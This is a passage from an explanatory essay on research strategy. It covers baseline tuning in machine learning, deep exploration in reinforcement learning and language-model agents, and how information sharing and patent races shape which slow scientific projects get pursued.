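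A comparison can also be unfair when both networks use the same training recipe. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, then trained each network with both recipes.

| Recipe | ResNet-50 accuracy | DeiT-S accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| Tuned for DeiT-S | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Each network is more accurate than the other when both are trained with its own recipe. When each uses its best recipe, DeiT-S leads by half a percentage point. Chance alone would not normally produce a gap that large, since ResNet-50's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across random starts.

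Poorly tuned baselines are still common. Several inventors of new optimisers compared them with AdamW run at the learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as most of the speedups the inventors had claimed. They also found that the ranking of two optimisers can flip near the end of training, when the learning rate falls, so researchers who compare half-finished runs can pick the wrong one.

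The best count of poorly tuned comparisons comes from research on LoRA, a method for adapting a trained language model to a new task with limited computing resources. LoRA freezes the model's weights and, for each large weight matrix it adapts, trains two small matrices whose product is added to the large one. Researchers have published dozens of claimed improvements. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 of these studies and found that 46 had used a single fixed learning rate. Only one had tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the small matrices together. When Lee, Ko and colleagues tuned the original LoRA and nine variants, all ten reached peak scores within 1–2% of one another.

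*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how a poorly chosen learning rate can make a new method look much better than the original. With a learning rate of one millionth, a variant called LoRA-GA solved 64.06% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the original LoRA solved 52.82%. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times as large, which partly makes up for a learning rate that is far too low. When the learning rate was 100 times higher, the best of all the variants solved 75.59% and the original 75.51%.

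### How much tuning a small model needs

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning has also damaged the reputation of small experiments in general. An earlier survey reported that scaling laws are unreliable when fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer. Lourie's team trained language models with 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted scaling laws to the best results, and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. For each run, they chose random values for seven settings, including the batch size and a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1. The quality of the fitted law depended heavily on how many combinations of settings they tried.

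| Combinations tried at each model size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | None visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but predicts larger models poorly |
| 256 | Accurate |

No other choice mattered as much. All six ways of counting parameters gave a reasonable law, although researchers have long argued about which parameters to count. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the prediction error by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it.

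Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

Lourie and colleagues explain this by the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, the number of independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss near the optimum. The loss there rises roughly with the square of the distance from the best settings. Settings whose loss is within g of the best therefore lie within a distance proportional to √g, and they fill a share of the γ-dimensional space proportional to g^(γ/2). As a result, the best of M random runs has a loss above the optimum by an amount proportional to M^(−2/γ). In their experiments, γ was about 2 for the smallest models and fell to 1 for larger ones. If 100 runs are enough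 when γ is 2, about 14 are enough when it is 1, but a model with a γ of 3 would need about 860.

### What this means for a probe

If a share s of combinations is near-optimal, n random tries include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Random combinations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

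A researcher who tries four random combinations on the smallest model therefore has a 72% chance of never testing the idea near its best. If the idea had a 20% chance of working, four failures should lower that only to about 15%. Sixty-four failures should lower it to close to 0.1%, assuming the benefit would show up at this size with good settings.

The extra tries on the small model take little computation. If the training data grows in proportion to the model's size, computation grows with the square of that size, so one run at 134 million parameters takes as much computation as 1,024 runs at 4 million. Trying 64 combinations on the small model takes a sixteenth of the computation of a single run on the larger one, which would have only a 28% chance of using near-optimal settings.

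The 7.9% depends on the very wide ranges Lourie's team searched. An experienced researcher would start with better guesses, at least for a familiar kind of method. But 0.1 bits per character is a generous definition of "near". The AutoScientists agents' first 34 experiments improved their language model by only about 0.02 bits per byte, which is almost the same unit for English text. If γ is 2, only about 1.6% of combinations would come within 0.02 bits of the best loss, so 64 tries would have a 64% chance of including one, and 256 tries a 98% chance. A probe for a small improvement may therefore need hundreds of runs.

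Repeating a test with the same settings can correct a noise error, but not a tuning failure or a threshold error. So if five laboratories copy their settings from the same paper and all fail, their results are little more evidence against the idea than a single failure. Unlike a threshold error, a tuning failure can be fixed without a larger model by trying other settings, and some failures that researchers have blamed on small scale are tuning failures.

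Programming mistakes are harder to fix this way, because every combination runs the same faulty code. Lourie and colleagues suggest that researchers suspect the settings, the model or the code if a method shows no scaling law even after a wide search, or if its best scores don't cluster in the expected pattern.

### Pre-norm and post-norm

Lourie's team tried this approach on the question of where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network in a steady range. The original 2017 design put them after each block's output is added to its input (post-norm). In 2018 other researchers moved them to the start of each block (pre-norm), which made training more stable. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings, but post-norm better for translation between languages with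 plenty of training text. A theoretical analysis in 2020 largely settled the question in favour of pre-norm.

| Model size | Post-norm runs | Pre-norm runs | Cost, in runs of a 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 511 | 128 | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 512 | 128 | 0.6 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 4.0 |

The whole experiment used about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model, most of it at the largest size. Post-norm was harder to tune at every stage. As the models grew, good settings became much more common for pre-norm but only slightly more common for post-norm, and many post-norm runs got stuck around a worse score. Pre-norm also improved faster over the sizes tested.

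The fitted curves were less decisive. When each design had its own loss floor, the curves predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those tested, but when the two shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm partly because a better design is no use if nobody can find good settings for it. That is a sensible reason for anyone about to train a model, but a weaker reason to abandon research on post-norm, since somebody might find an easier way to tune it. They also knew the accepted answer before they started, so an open question would have been a harder test of the method.

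### Where more tuning stops helping

Good tuning does not make long extrapolations reliable. Lourie's team fitted several scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because predictions for very large models depend mostly on the floor that the curve approaches as models grow, which is hard to estimate from small models. The laws worked up to roughly ten times the size of the models used to fit them, and the team advises comparing methods near the sizes tested. Tuning small models well would therefore not show that two methods' scaling curves cross at a size a thousand times larger.

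The approach also works only for changes to the model. Models trained on the same text have similar abilities when their losses are equal, so a researcher can use the loss to judge a new design. When the training text differs, more tuning may make comparisons less noisy, but a lower loss would no longer show which dataset produces the more capable model.

This is in some tension with the results on Muon, where the wrong settings did more damage as models grew. Both findings can be right, because a larger share of settings may be good in a large model even though the best ones have changed. Lourie's team also used only AdamW, while Qiu's team measured computation saved, which magnifies small differences in loss.

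### What each view gains

Advocates of breadth gain the most, because a poorly tuned idea needs many short runs. At less than an hour each, 256 runs of the smallest model would take one GPU under 11 days. How they divide those runs matters, though. Trying one random combination of settings on each of 64 ideas would test about five of the ideas near their best, while trying 16 on each of four ideas would test about three. The first plan is better if any good idea will do, but it leaves about 59 ideas that failed without a fair test, and researchers should not record those as refuted.

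Advocates of patience are right that a good idea can fail repeatedly. After failed attempts, for example, an AI agent dropped a method that works. But a few more days of computing can fix this kind of failure, so it is no reason for a funder to wait ten years.

Those who favour stopping early can first ask for more thorough tuning. If a team has tried 256 combinations of settings and still lost to a well-tuned baseline, the idea's supporters can no longer plausibly blame the settings, although they can still blame the scale. The LoRA results also suggest that many new directions look promising only because nobody tuned the old method. A funder's stopping rule could fix in advance how many combinations the team will try and require the same number for the baseline.

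## Exploration when the reward comes only after a long sequence of steps

Trying more settings works because a single run can find a good one. It works much less well when success takes a long series of correct decisions and the reward comes only after the last. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, is useful for studying this problem because researchers can build small versions of it and calculate how long each search method will take.

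Researchers call the learning program an *agent*. At each step the agent is in a *state*, such as a position in a maze, and chooses an *action*, such as turning left. The action leads to a new state and may bring a *reward*, a number that is negative for a penalty. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the aim is to collect as much total reward per episode as possible.

An agent that only repeats what has worked best so far can miss a better action it has hardly tried. The usual remedy is random one-step exploration, in which the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimated value but, with a small probability, say 10%, picks one at random. Each random choice is independent of the one before.

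### The deep-sea grid

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where this remedy fails. In a grid with N rows and N columns, the agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row at every step, going either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner opens only if the agent goes right at every step. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N. The chest is equally likely to hold a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and its contents stay the same from one episode to the next. The agent has two actions, and the one that moves it right can differ from cell to cell.

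An agent that presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)^N, so it needs 2^N episodes on average. That is about a million for N = 20, a billion for N = 30 and a quadrillion for N = 50.

Learning from the rewards makes the agent even less likely to reach the chest. The treasure and the bomb cancel out, so the chest is worth nothing on average, and every move towards it carries a small penalty. An agent that always takes the best-looking action turns away and may never open the chest. If it acts randomly 10% of the time, it moves right only 5% of the time in cells it has already learned, and the chance of 20 such moves in a row is about one in 10²⁶.

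An agent that experiments only where it can learn something immediately also fails. Once it has found the correct button in the first cell, pressing that button again costs money and reveals nothing new, so the agent never reaches the cells where it could learn more.

Osband and colleagues use the term *deep exploration* for methods that also consider what an action will let the agent learn later. In the grid, the agent does best by moving right whenever it knows how and guessing otherwise. A wrong guess spoils that episode but reveals the correct button, so the agent gets at least one cell further each episode.

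| Way of exploring | Episodes needed | N = 20 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right whenever the agent knows how | (N + 1)/2 on average | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| Assume treasure until the chest is open | At most N | 20 | 30 |
| Randomised value functions | Up to about 2N on average | 40 | 60 |
| Press buttons at random | 2^N on average | 1 million | 1.1 billion |
| Experiment only for immediate information | May never succeed | | |

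Running many independent random explorers in parallel hardly helps. For N = 30, a thousand explorers would still need about a million episodes each. Doubling the number of explorers offsets only one extra step, so a thousand explorers offset about ten steps and a million offset about twenty. The repeated-probe formula from the case for breadth still applies, but each probe misses with a probability so close to 1 that repetition helps very little.

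### Randomised value functions

A value function Q(s, a) gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Most agents keep a single best estimate of this function. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) proposed that the agent instead draw a random value function at the start of each episode, from those that fit the data reasonably well, and follow it until the episode ends.

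An agent can explore by adding random noise to its recorded rewards and fitting its value function to the altered data. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the agent has tried an action n times, the action's estimated value varies by roughly σ/√n from one draw of the noise to the next. Estimates for well-tested actions therefore barely change, while the estimate for a rarely tried action is sometimes very high, and the agent then tries it.

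In the deep-sea grid, the chest holds treasure in about half of the agent's draws until the agent opens it. In those episodes the agent moves right whenever it knows how, so it needs at most about twice as many episodes as an agent that always assumes treasure. If it drew a new value function at every step instead of once per episode, it would have only an even chance of moving right each time and would again need 2^N episodes.

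Always assuming there is treasure works even better in the grid, but Osband and colleagues prefer random draws because optimistic methods are hard to compute in large problems.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of exploration because players have to cross several rooms and rarely score. Bootstrapped DQN, a neural-network method related to randomised value functions, commits to a plan for a whole episode, but it scored only 100 points, according to *Go-Explore* (2019). An average human scores 4,753.

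Go-Explore, a method developed at Uber, keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, restores the game to that point, explores from there with random actions, and adds any new places to the archive. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, report an average score of 43,791 without game-specific knowledge, compared with a previous best of 11,618. They attribute earlier failures to programs losing track of promising places and to random actions that diverted programs on the way back to distant ones.

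If an agent in the deep-sea grid could save its position after every correct move, each step would take two tries on average, or 2N tries in all instead of 2^N episodes. But the agent would need some way to tell which positions were worth saving.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, use unfamiliarity to guide exploration. Their method runs groups of explorers that move more or less at random. When an explorer dies, it restarts from the saved position of its group's leader, the explorer with the highest score. If scores are tied, the leader is the one in the least familiar place. An agent trained on the resulting routes averaged 196,312 points. Exploration failed without the unfamiliarity measure. With the total number of explorers fixed, two or four groups did better than one or eight.

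Random explorers completed a very long task, which is good evidence for breadth, but they succeeded only because they shared partial progress. Both methods also rely on a simulator that can return to any saved point, which a laboratory studying patients or building a reactor does not have.

### Parallel agents that share what they learn

In concurrent reinforcement learning, many agents explore the same environment at once and share their data. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) argue that the agents need to use new data from one another immediately (adaptivity), carry through a sequence of actions long enough to learn from it (commitment), and divide the possibilities among themselves (diversity).

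A chain of 100 points illustrates what happens when agents explore without commitment. Every agent starts in the middle and has 150 steps. One end gives a reward of +100 and the other −100, but the agents don't know which is which, and each step in between carries a small penalty. As soon as one agent reaches either end, all of them learn which end has the positive reward, and those going the wrong way still have time to turn round.

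Suppose each agent makes a new guess at every step about which end is good. It keeps changing direction and stays near the middle. By a rough calculation, only about one agent in 10,000 would reach either end in time. An agent that kept its first guess would reach an end in about 50 steps, and the whole team would then learn which end is good, even if the guess was wrong.

A second example shows why a group of agents needs diversity. The agents choose among ten separate chains, each five steps long, and only the last step gives a reward. The ten rewards have the same expected value, but some are slightly more uncertain than others. An optimistic agent picks the chain with the highest plausible reward, which is the most uncertain one. All the agents have the same data and make the same calculation, so they all pick the same chain until enough results come back. Scientists can also crowd into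 one project, though usually for other reasons.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution is *seed sampling*. Each agent draws a random number z for each uncertain quantity, called a seed, and keeps it throughout. If the team's current estimate of a chain's payoff is μ, with standard deviation σ, the agent acts as though the payoff were

μ + σz

Suppose μ is 0 and σ is 10. An agent with a seed of 1.2 values the chain at 12, while one with a seed of −0.5 values it at −5, so they make different choices. If later data change μ to 4 and σ to 1, the two agents' values become 5.2 and 3.5. The agents keep their different estimates while there is no evidence, and the estimates converge as evidence accumulates.

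In the ten-chain example, it took 100,000 optimistic agents to match the average result of 100 agents using seed sampling. Agents that drew a new guess at every step did as well as those using seed sampling, because an agent could not leave a chain once it had entered. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy then tried a harder problem, in which 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network of 100 points. The last column below gives each method's *regret*, which is how much less total reward its agents earned than if they had always taken the best path.

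| Method | Adaptivity | Commitment | Diversity | Regret compared with seed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New guess at every step | Yes | No | Yes | 191% higher |
| Shared optimism | Yes | Yes | No | 49.9% higher |
| Seed sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

These problems are deliberately simple, and the agents start with an accurate description of what they don't know. In *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy (2018) used neural networks on a more realistic task. The agents had to swing up a pole hanging from a cart and balance it, and they earned a reward only while the pole was upright and nearly still, with the cart in the centre. A hundred parallel agents that chose actions at random 10% of the time never received a reward, while agents using seed sampling quickly learned to balance the pole.

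In *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a related method, the upper bound on each agent's regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents cut the bound to a tenth. Adding random explorers in the deep-sea grid helps much less.

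These results suggest that patience and breadth conflict less. A laboratory with a hundred agents could give each one a different assumption to work on until the shared evidence went against it. The laboratory would then be making many attempts in parallel, as advocates of breadth want, but each attempt would have to be long enough to produce an informative result.

### Exploration collapse in language-model agents

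Agents built on language models can stop exploring once they find something that works reasonably well. Researchers call this *exploration collapse*. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it in a maze of 25 rooms with an agent called Reflexion, which writes notes after each episode and reads them before the next. Over 20 episodes, Reflexion settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the reward of 80. The same language model without notes was less consistent but occasionally found the larger reward. In three text adventure games, Reflexion usually had a higher average score than the model without notes but a lower best score.

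APEX, Li and colleagues' method, keeps a map of milestones and the steps needed to reach them. It adds options that the agent noticed but never tried, and always tries new milestones first. APEX had the highest final score on all nine adventure games in the main test. Its smallest relative lead over the next-best method was 322 points to 314, and its largest was 46 to 19. Memory therefore doesn't have to narrow an agent's search if it also records what the agent hasn't tried.

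Agents can also give up on a route after a few failures. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, placed agents at the bottom of a river with three positions. Swimming downstream always earns 0.005. The top is worth 1, but each attempt to move up works only 35% of the time. The Reflexion agent gave up and settled for the small reward. The task required only a little persistence, since an agent that kept trying would reach the top within five moves about 55% of the time.

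Arumugam and Griffiths did better by having language models carry out the steps of an older algorithm. One model drew a plausible guess about the river, another acted on that guess for the whole episode, and a third updated the record. The method failed with GPT-4o but matched the original algorithm with the stronger o1-mini. It struggled again on a longer river, so even a good exploration method needs a model that can carry it out.

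Training can narrow an agent's behaviour too. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with reinforcement learning on unfamiliar puzzles. One model, with 1.5 billion parameters, raised its single-attempt success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, from 16.3% to 25.6%. But the share of puzzles it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. After training, the seven extra attempts added little because most failed on the same puzzles. Two of the other three models improved on both measures in Sokoban, but training lowered the eight-attempt success rate of all four models on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes.

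Teaching the 1.5-billion-parameter model first to describe its position and predict the result of each move raised its Sokoban scores to 59.8% with one attempt and 69.5% with eight. Rewarding exploration directly may also help. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that agents trained only on task rewards mostly gained little or nothing from a separate exploration stage, but that training them to explore helped.

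Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, varied the agent's plans instead of its individual actions. Extra randomness in the actions often achieves nothing, such as when the agent taps a different part of the same button. In their method, the agent first writes a short strategy with extra randomness, then chooses its actions more predictably. On a set of programming problems, the original model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training with this method, the model solved 73% on a single attempt, compared with 64% for the best competing method. Evidently, some problems the original model never solved in those attempts needed a different plan.

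### How research differs from the grid

In the deep-sea grid, the agent gets no evidence about the chest until the last step. Research usually provides some evidence along the way, such as a protein in a mouse's muscle or a falling price for solar panels. If a sign of progress appears after every m correct steps, and the agent can return to that point, random exploration takes (N/m) · 2^m tries on average.

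| Steps between signs of progress | Average tries for a 30-step task |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion |
| 15 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 3,072 |
| 5 | 192 |
| 1 | 60 |

If useful feedback came every ten steps, a thousand agents that shared their progress would finish in about five rounds. The length of the whole programme therefore matters much less than its longest stretch without useful feedback. A funder choosing between funding a few directions for longer and funding more directions should ask how long that stretch is likely to be, and whether a better measurement could shorten it.

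Even a failed attempt can be informative. Arumugam and Griffiths also gave agents eight tries to find a code of three different digits. After each guess, the agents learned whether each digit was in the right place, in the wrong place or absent. Even a guess with all three digits absent cut the 720 possible codes to 210. Without feedback, eight guesses would find the code about 1% of the time.

Early signs can also mislead. In the grid, the penalty for each correct move discourages the agent from continuing, and in Li and colleagues' maze, the reward of 40 kept Reflexion from reaching the reward of 80. A small language model that gets worse when it writes out its reasoning is a similar case from research.

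Researchers also choose their steps better than a coin toss would. A team that makes the right choice 90% of the time at each of 30 steps needs about 24 attempts on average to get them all right. At 70%, it needs about 44,000. Making many attempts can therefore work even without feedback, if the people or agents are good enough at each step. In this example, improving their accuracy from 70% to 90% helps more than a thousandfold increase in their number.

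The other big difference is that an agent in the grid knows how long the task is. After N moves, it opens the chest and learns what is inside. Researchers rarely know how many steps remain, or whether there is a reward at the end. If they knew that a direction led to a reward, they could try it for one step, then start again and take two, then four, and keep doubling. They would reach a reward N steps away after fewer than 4N steps in total, or 63 steps if N is 30. But if there is no reward, the doubling never ends, so a funder still has to decide when another attempt costs more than it is likely to return.

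## Whether competing scientists and firms neglect slow projects

Seed sampling works because a designer gives each agent its own assumption and makes the agent keep it. Nobody does this for scientists or companies, who choose their own projects based partly on what they hear about other people's results and partly on what they expect to gain by finishing first. Either influence could draw them away from slow directions, even in a field with enough people to cover every direction.

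### How a group can drop the better method

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They already know how well the old treatment works, so using it teaches them nothing about the new one. Their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each researcher uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

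Suppose the new treatment really is better. An experiment on it still has a 40% chance of a bad result, compared with 60% if the treatment were worse. The chance that two experiments both go badly is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. By Bayes' rule, each bad result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most confident researcher starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94, and after hearing both results has odds of 0.86, a 46% chance. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, and nobody runs the experiment that could correct the mistake. Without the colleague's result, the most confident researcher would have put the chance at 56% and tried again.

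Secrecy can also keep researchers from adopting the better treatment. If the researchers continued, and every new result was as informative as these, a group that shared everything would eventually abandon the better treatment with probability (2/3)², or 44%. If they shared nothing, the probability that both researchers who began with the new treatment would abandon it would be only 30%, but the other two would never hear of a success. On average, 22% of the researchers would end up with the better treatment, compared with 56% under full sharing.

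Partial sharing can avoid both problems. Zollman simulated small groups in which some people heard from everyone and others only from their neighbours. Groups arranged in a ring, where each person heard from two others, settled on the better method more often than fully connected groups, but took much longer. The same trade-off between accuracy and speed appeared across all possible networks of six people. When only one person was still using the new method, the chance that nobody would use it in the next round was almost three times as high in a fully connected group as in the most reliable network.

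In this model, isolation protects against errors caused by noise by giving an idea more tries. It would have done little about Palmer's failure to find stomach bacteria, because isolated researchers using the same stain and suction tube would probably have missed them too.

### When less sharing helps

The result depends heavily on how much better the new method is and how many scientists there are. Zollman's simulations compared a method that works 50% of the time with one that works 50.1% of the time. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the model with other values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 scientists and the original 50.1%, fully connected groups found the better method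 in 99.12% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds, while rings always found it but took 1,977.

By the usual power calculation, a study would need about two million trials to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 50.1% from a known rate of 50%, but only about 3,100 to distinguish 52.5% from 50%. A group that wrongly drops a method with a 0.1-percentage-point advantage loses very little.

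Still, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring's advantage grew when scientists ran fewer trials per round or worked in smaller groups. Unfashionable directions often have few researchers and small samples, so the effect could matter most for them. But hiding results is a poor remedy when data are already scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer that researchers collect more data before giving up, or that some keep testing the method that looks worse. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, full sharing did better than a ring once agents tried the apparently worse option often enough.

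In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that variety matters only when a problem is difficult. He cites several experiments in which groups sometimes searched better when their members had less information about one another. He also describes exploration as a kind of public good. The person who tries a doubtful idea spends their own resources on it, but everyone else can use the result, so individuals may explore too little.

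Scientists often learn that their colleagues have left a direction but don't see the data behind the decision, and this can mislead them in a different way. Suppose people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue, but keep their draws private. The first person draws two reds and a blue, and says red. The second draws two blues and a red, but knows that the first person saw at least two reds. The two draws together contain at least as many reds as blues, so the second person also says red. Everyone after that has the same reason to follow. If nine people in a row drew two blues and a red, all ten would say red, even though they had drawn 19 blue marbles and 11 red ones between them. More sharing would fix this if people shared their draws as well as their conclusions.

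### The race to be first

Even well-informed researchers may avoid slow projects if the first to finish gets most of the reward. Bryan and Lemus (2017) argue in *The direction of innovation* that firms race towards easier but less valuable discoveries. In a later version of the argument, *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) give the example of a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. The vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first, and the drug is worth 6 if it comes first. Whichever comes second loses half its value because there is less disease left to prevent or treat. Developing the vaccine first therefore yields 10 + 3 = 13 in total, and developing the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11.

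Suppose a company working on the vaccine succeeds at a rate of 10% a year, and a company working on the drug at 20% a year. The vaccine then brings in 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 a year on average, and the drug 0.20 × 6 = 1.2. A single company would still start with the vaccine if it discounted future income by 5% a year, because it could go on to develop the drug afterwards. With many rivals, a company has little chance of making the second discovery, so it cares more about making the first. In the model, this adds a term to the case for the drug:

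(N − 1) · (λ_B π_B − λ_A π_A)

Here N is the number of companies, λ is the rate of success, π is the value of coming first, A is the vaccine and B is the drug. In this example, the term is 0.2 for two companies and 1.8 for ten. Two companies would both work on the vaccine, but with three or more, at least one would do better by switching to the drug.

A planner in charge of all the companies would do the opposite. With enough companies, both discoveries come quickly, so the planner can assign every company to the more valuable one first. Making a field more profitable can therefore attract more competitors and worsen the choice of projects.

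Bryan and colleagues fitted their model to the projects that companies started in the first six months of the covid pandemic, before governments offered large subsidies for vaccines. They estimate that a planner would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Racing explains only a small part of the vaccine shortfall, since they calculate that 10.2% of the gap would remain if companies earned the full social value of their inventions. Most of the shortfall arose because a vaccine benefits many people who never pay its maker.

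Bryan and Lemus also find that competing firms sometimes choose inventions that are too difficult, because they can keep a larger share of the value. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, argue that competitors put too much effort into the problems with the highest returns and tackle them too soon. A slow project with high enough returns could therefore attract too many people.

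### Rushed protein structures

Racing is hard to observe directly because outsiders rarely know who is working on what or how good the results are. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, could measure both in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which holds standard measures of each structure's quality. Clancy explains in a newsletter on the economics of innovation that the scientists also report when they took their samples to a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays. Hill and Stein could therefore tell when several teams were working on the same protein.

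In their model, scientists decide how long to let a project mature. More time improves the work but gives rivals a chance to publish first. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, reports that teams that finished second were nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations.

Suppose each rival has a 10% chance of publishing in the next month. With one rival, another month of work reduces a paper's citations by an average of 0.10 × 21%, or 2.1%. With five rivals, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%, and the average reduction rises to 8.6%. A month of improvements may therefore stop being worthwhile as the number of rivals grows.

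The data fitted the model. Structures that looked more important beforehand attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first, which suggests that the lower quality came from competition and not just from important proteins being harder to work on. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the rushed structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971.

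This is good evidence that competition makes people hurry, but weaker evidence that it makes them avoid slow directions. Most of the scientists had already chosen similar work in the same field, and the most valuable projects drew more people.

### Cancer trials and the patent clock

Researchers can estimate how long a cancer drug project will take before anyone starts it. A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, so a trial takes longer when patients already survive for many years. A company paid for one trial in advanced prostate cancer, which took three years and followed patients for a median of 12.8 months. The US National Cancer Institute paid for another in early prostate cancer, which took 18 years and followed patients for a median of 9.1 years.

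Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, checked whether this pattern was general. They used a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and patients' survival records to compare 201 groups of patients, defined by cancer type and stage. The totals by stage show that research strongly favoured patients with little time left.

| Patients | Alive after five years | Trials |
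|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Few | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer still where it began | About 70% | 6,083 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | | About 500 |

Across the 201 groups, a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The relationship held when Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients in each group.

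Blood cancers help separate the effect of long trials from other reasons early cancers might have fewer trials, such as fewer promising ideas or patients who are less willing to try new drugs. Regulators accept changes in blood and bone marrow as evidence that a blood cancer drug works, so companies don't have to wait for survival results. Among blood cancers, patient groups with better survival did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers also had about twice as many trials overall as other cancers with similar survival. Where survival was poor and trials were short anyway, the two kinds of cancer had similar numbers of trials, so blood cancers don't seem to be easier to study in general.

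This suggests that long trials deter research, but a sensible public funder would also prefer quick results, all else equal. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private trials. For each ten-point increase in survival, the number of public trials fell by 8.6%, and private trials fell by a further 4.4%. Only this further fall is evidence that companies neglect slow projects more than governments do. About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted more than 20 years, and public bodies funded essentially all of them. The registry listed no sponsor for about half the trials, but this would bias the comparison only if the missing data were related to survival.

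Companies might avoid long trials for two reasons. The first is that trials use up patent time. A US patent lasts 20 years from the application, which drug companies usually file before trials begin, so a drug has about 17 protected years left after a three-year trial and two after an 18-year trial. The second is impatience, meaning that a company discounts future income more heavily than society does. To see how the two combine, suppose that society values each year 5% less than the year before, and an impatient company values it 10% less. The table gives the company's valuation of its protected years as a share of society's valuation of all the years in which people use the drug.

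| What limits the company | Three-year trial | 18-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patent length only | 58% | 10% |
| Impatience only | 43% | 19% |
| Both | 35% | 4% |

(The calculation uses Budish and colleagues' formula, with discount rates chosen for illustration.)

Either cause would make long trials less attractive, and the data on cancer trials can't show which matters more. Starting the patent clock when a drug goes on sale would stop long trials from using up patent life, but it wouldn't address impatience. Subsidies for long trials would help with both problems, as would valid early measures of benefit like those for blood cancers.

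A 2010 law could help show whether patent length or impatience leads companies to neglect long trials. It gives biologic drugs, which are made using living cells, 12 years of protection starting at approval, however long the trials took. If companies then began more long trials of biologics than of other drugs, that would suggest patent length matters. Otherwise, impatience would be the more likely explanation, at least where the 12 years outlasted the patent.

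Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. But this estimate covers the whole effect of long trials on research, including the part that would remain if companies were as patient as governments.

### Late citations and narrower topics
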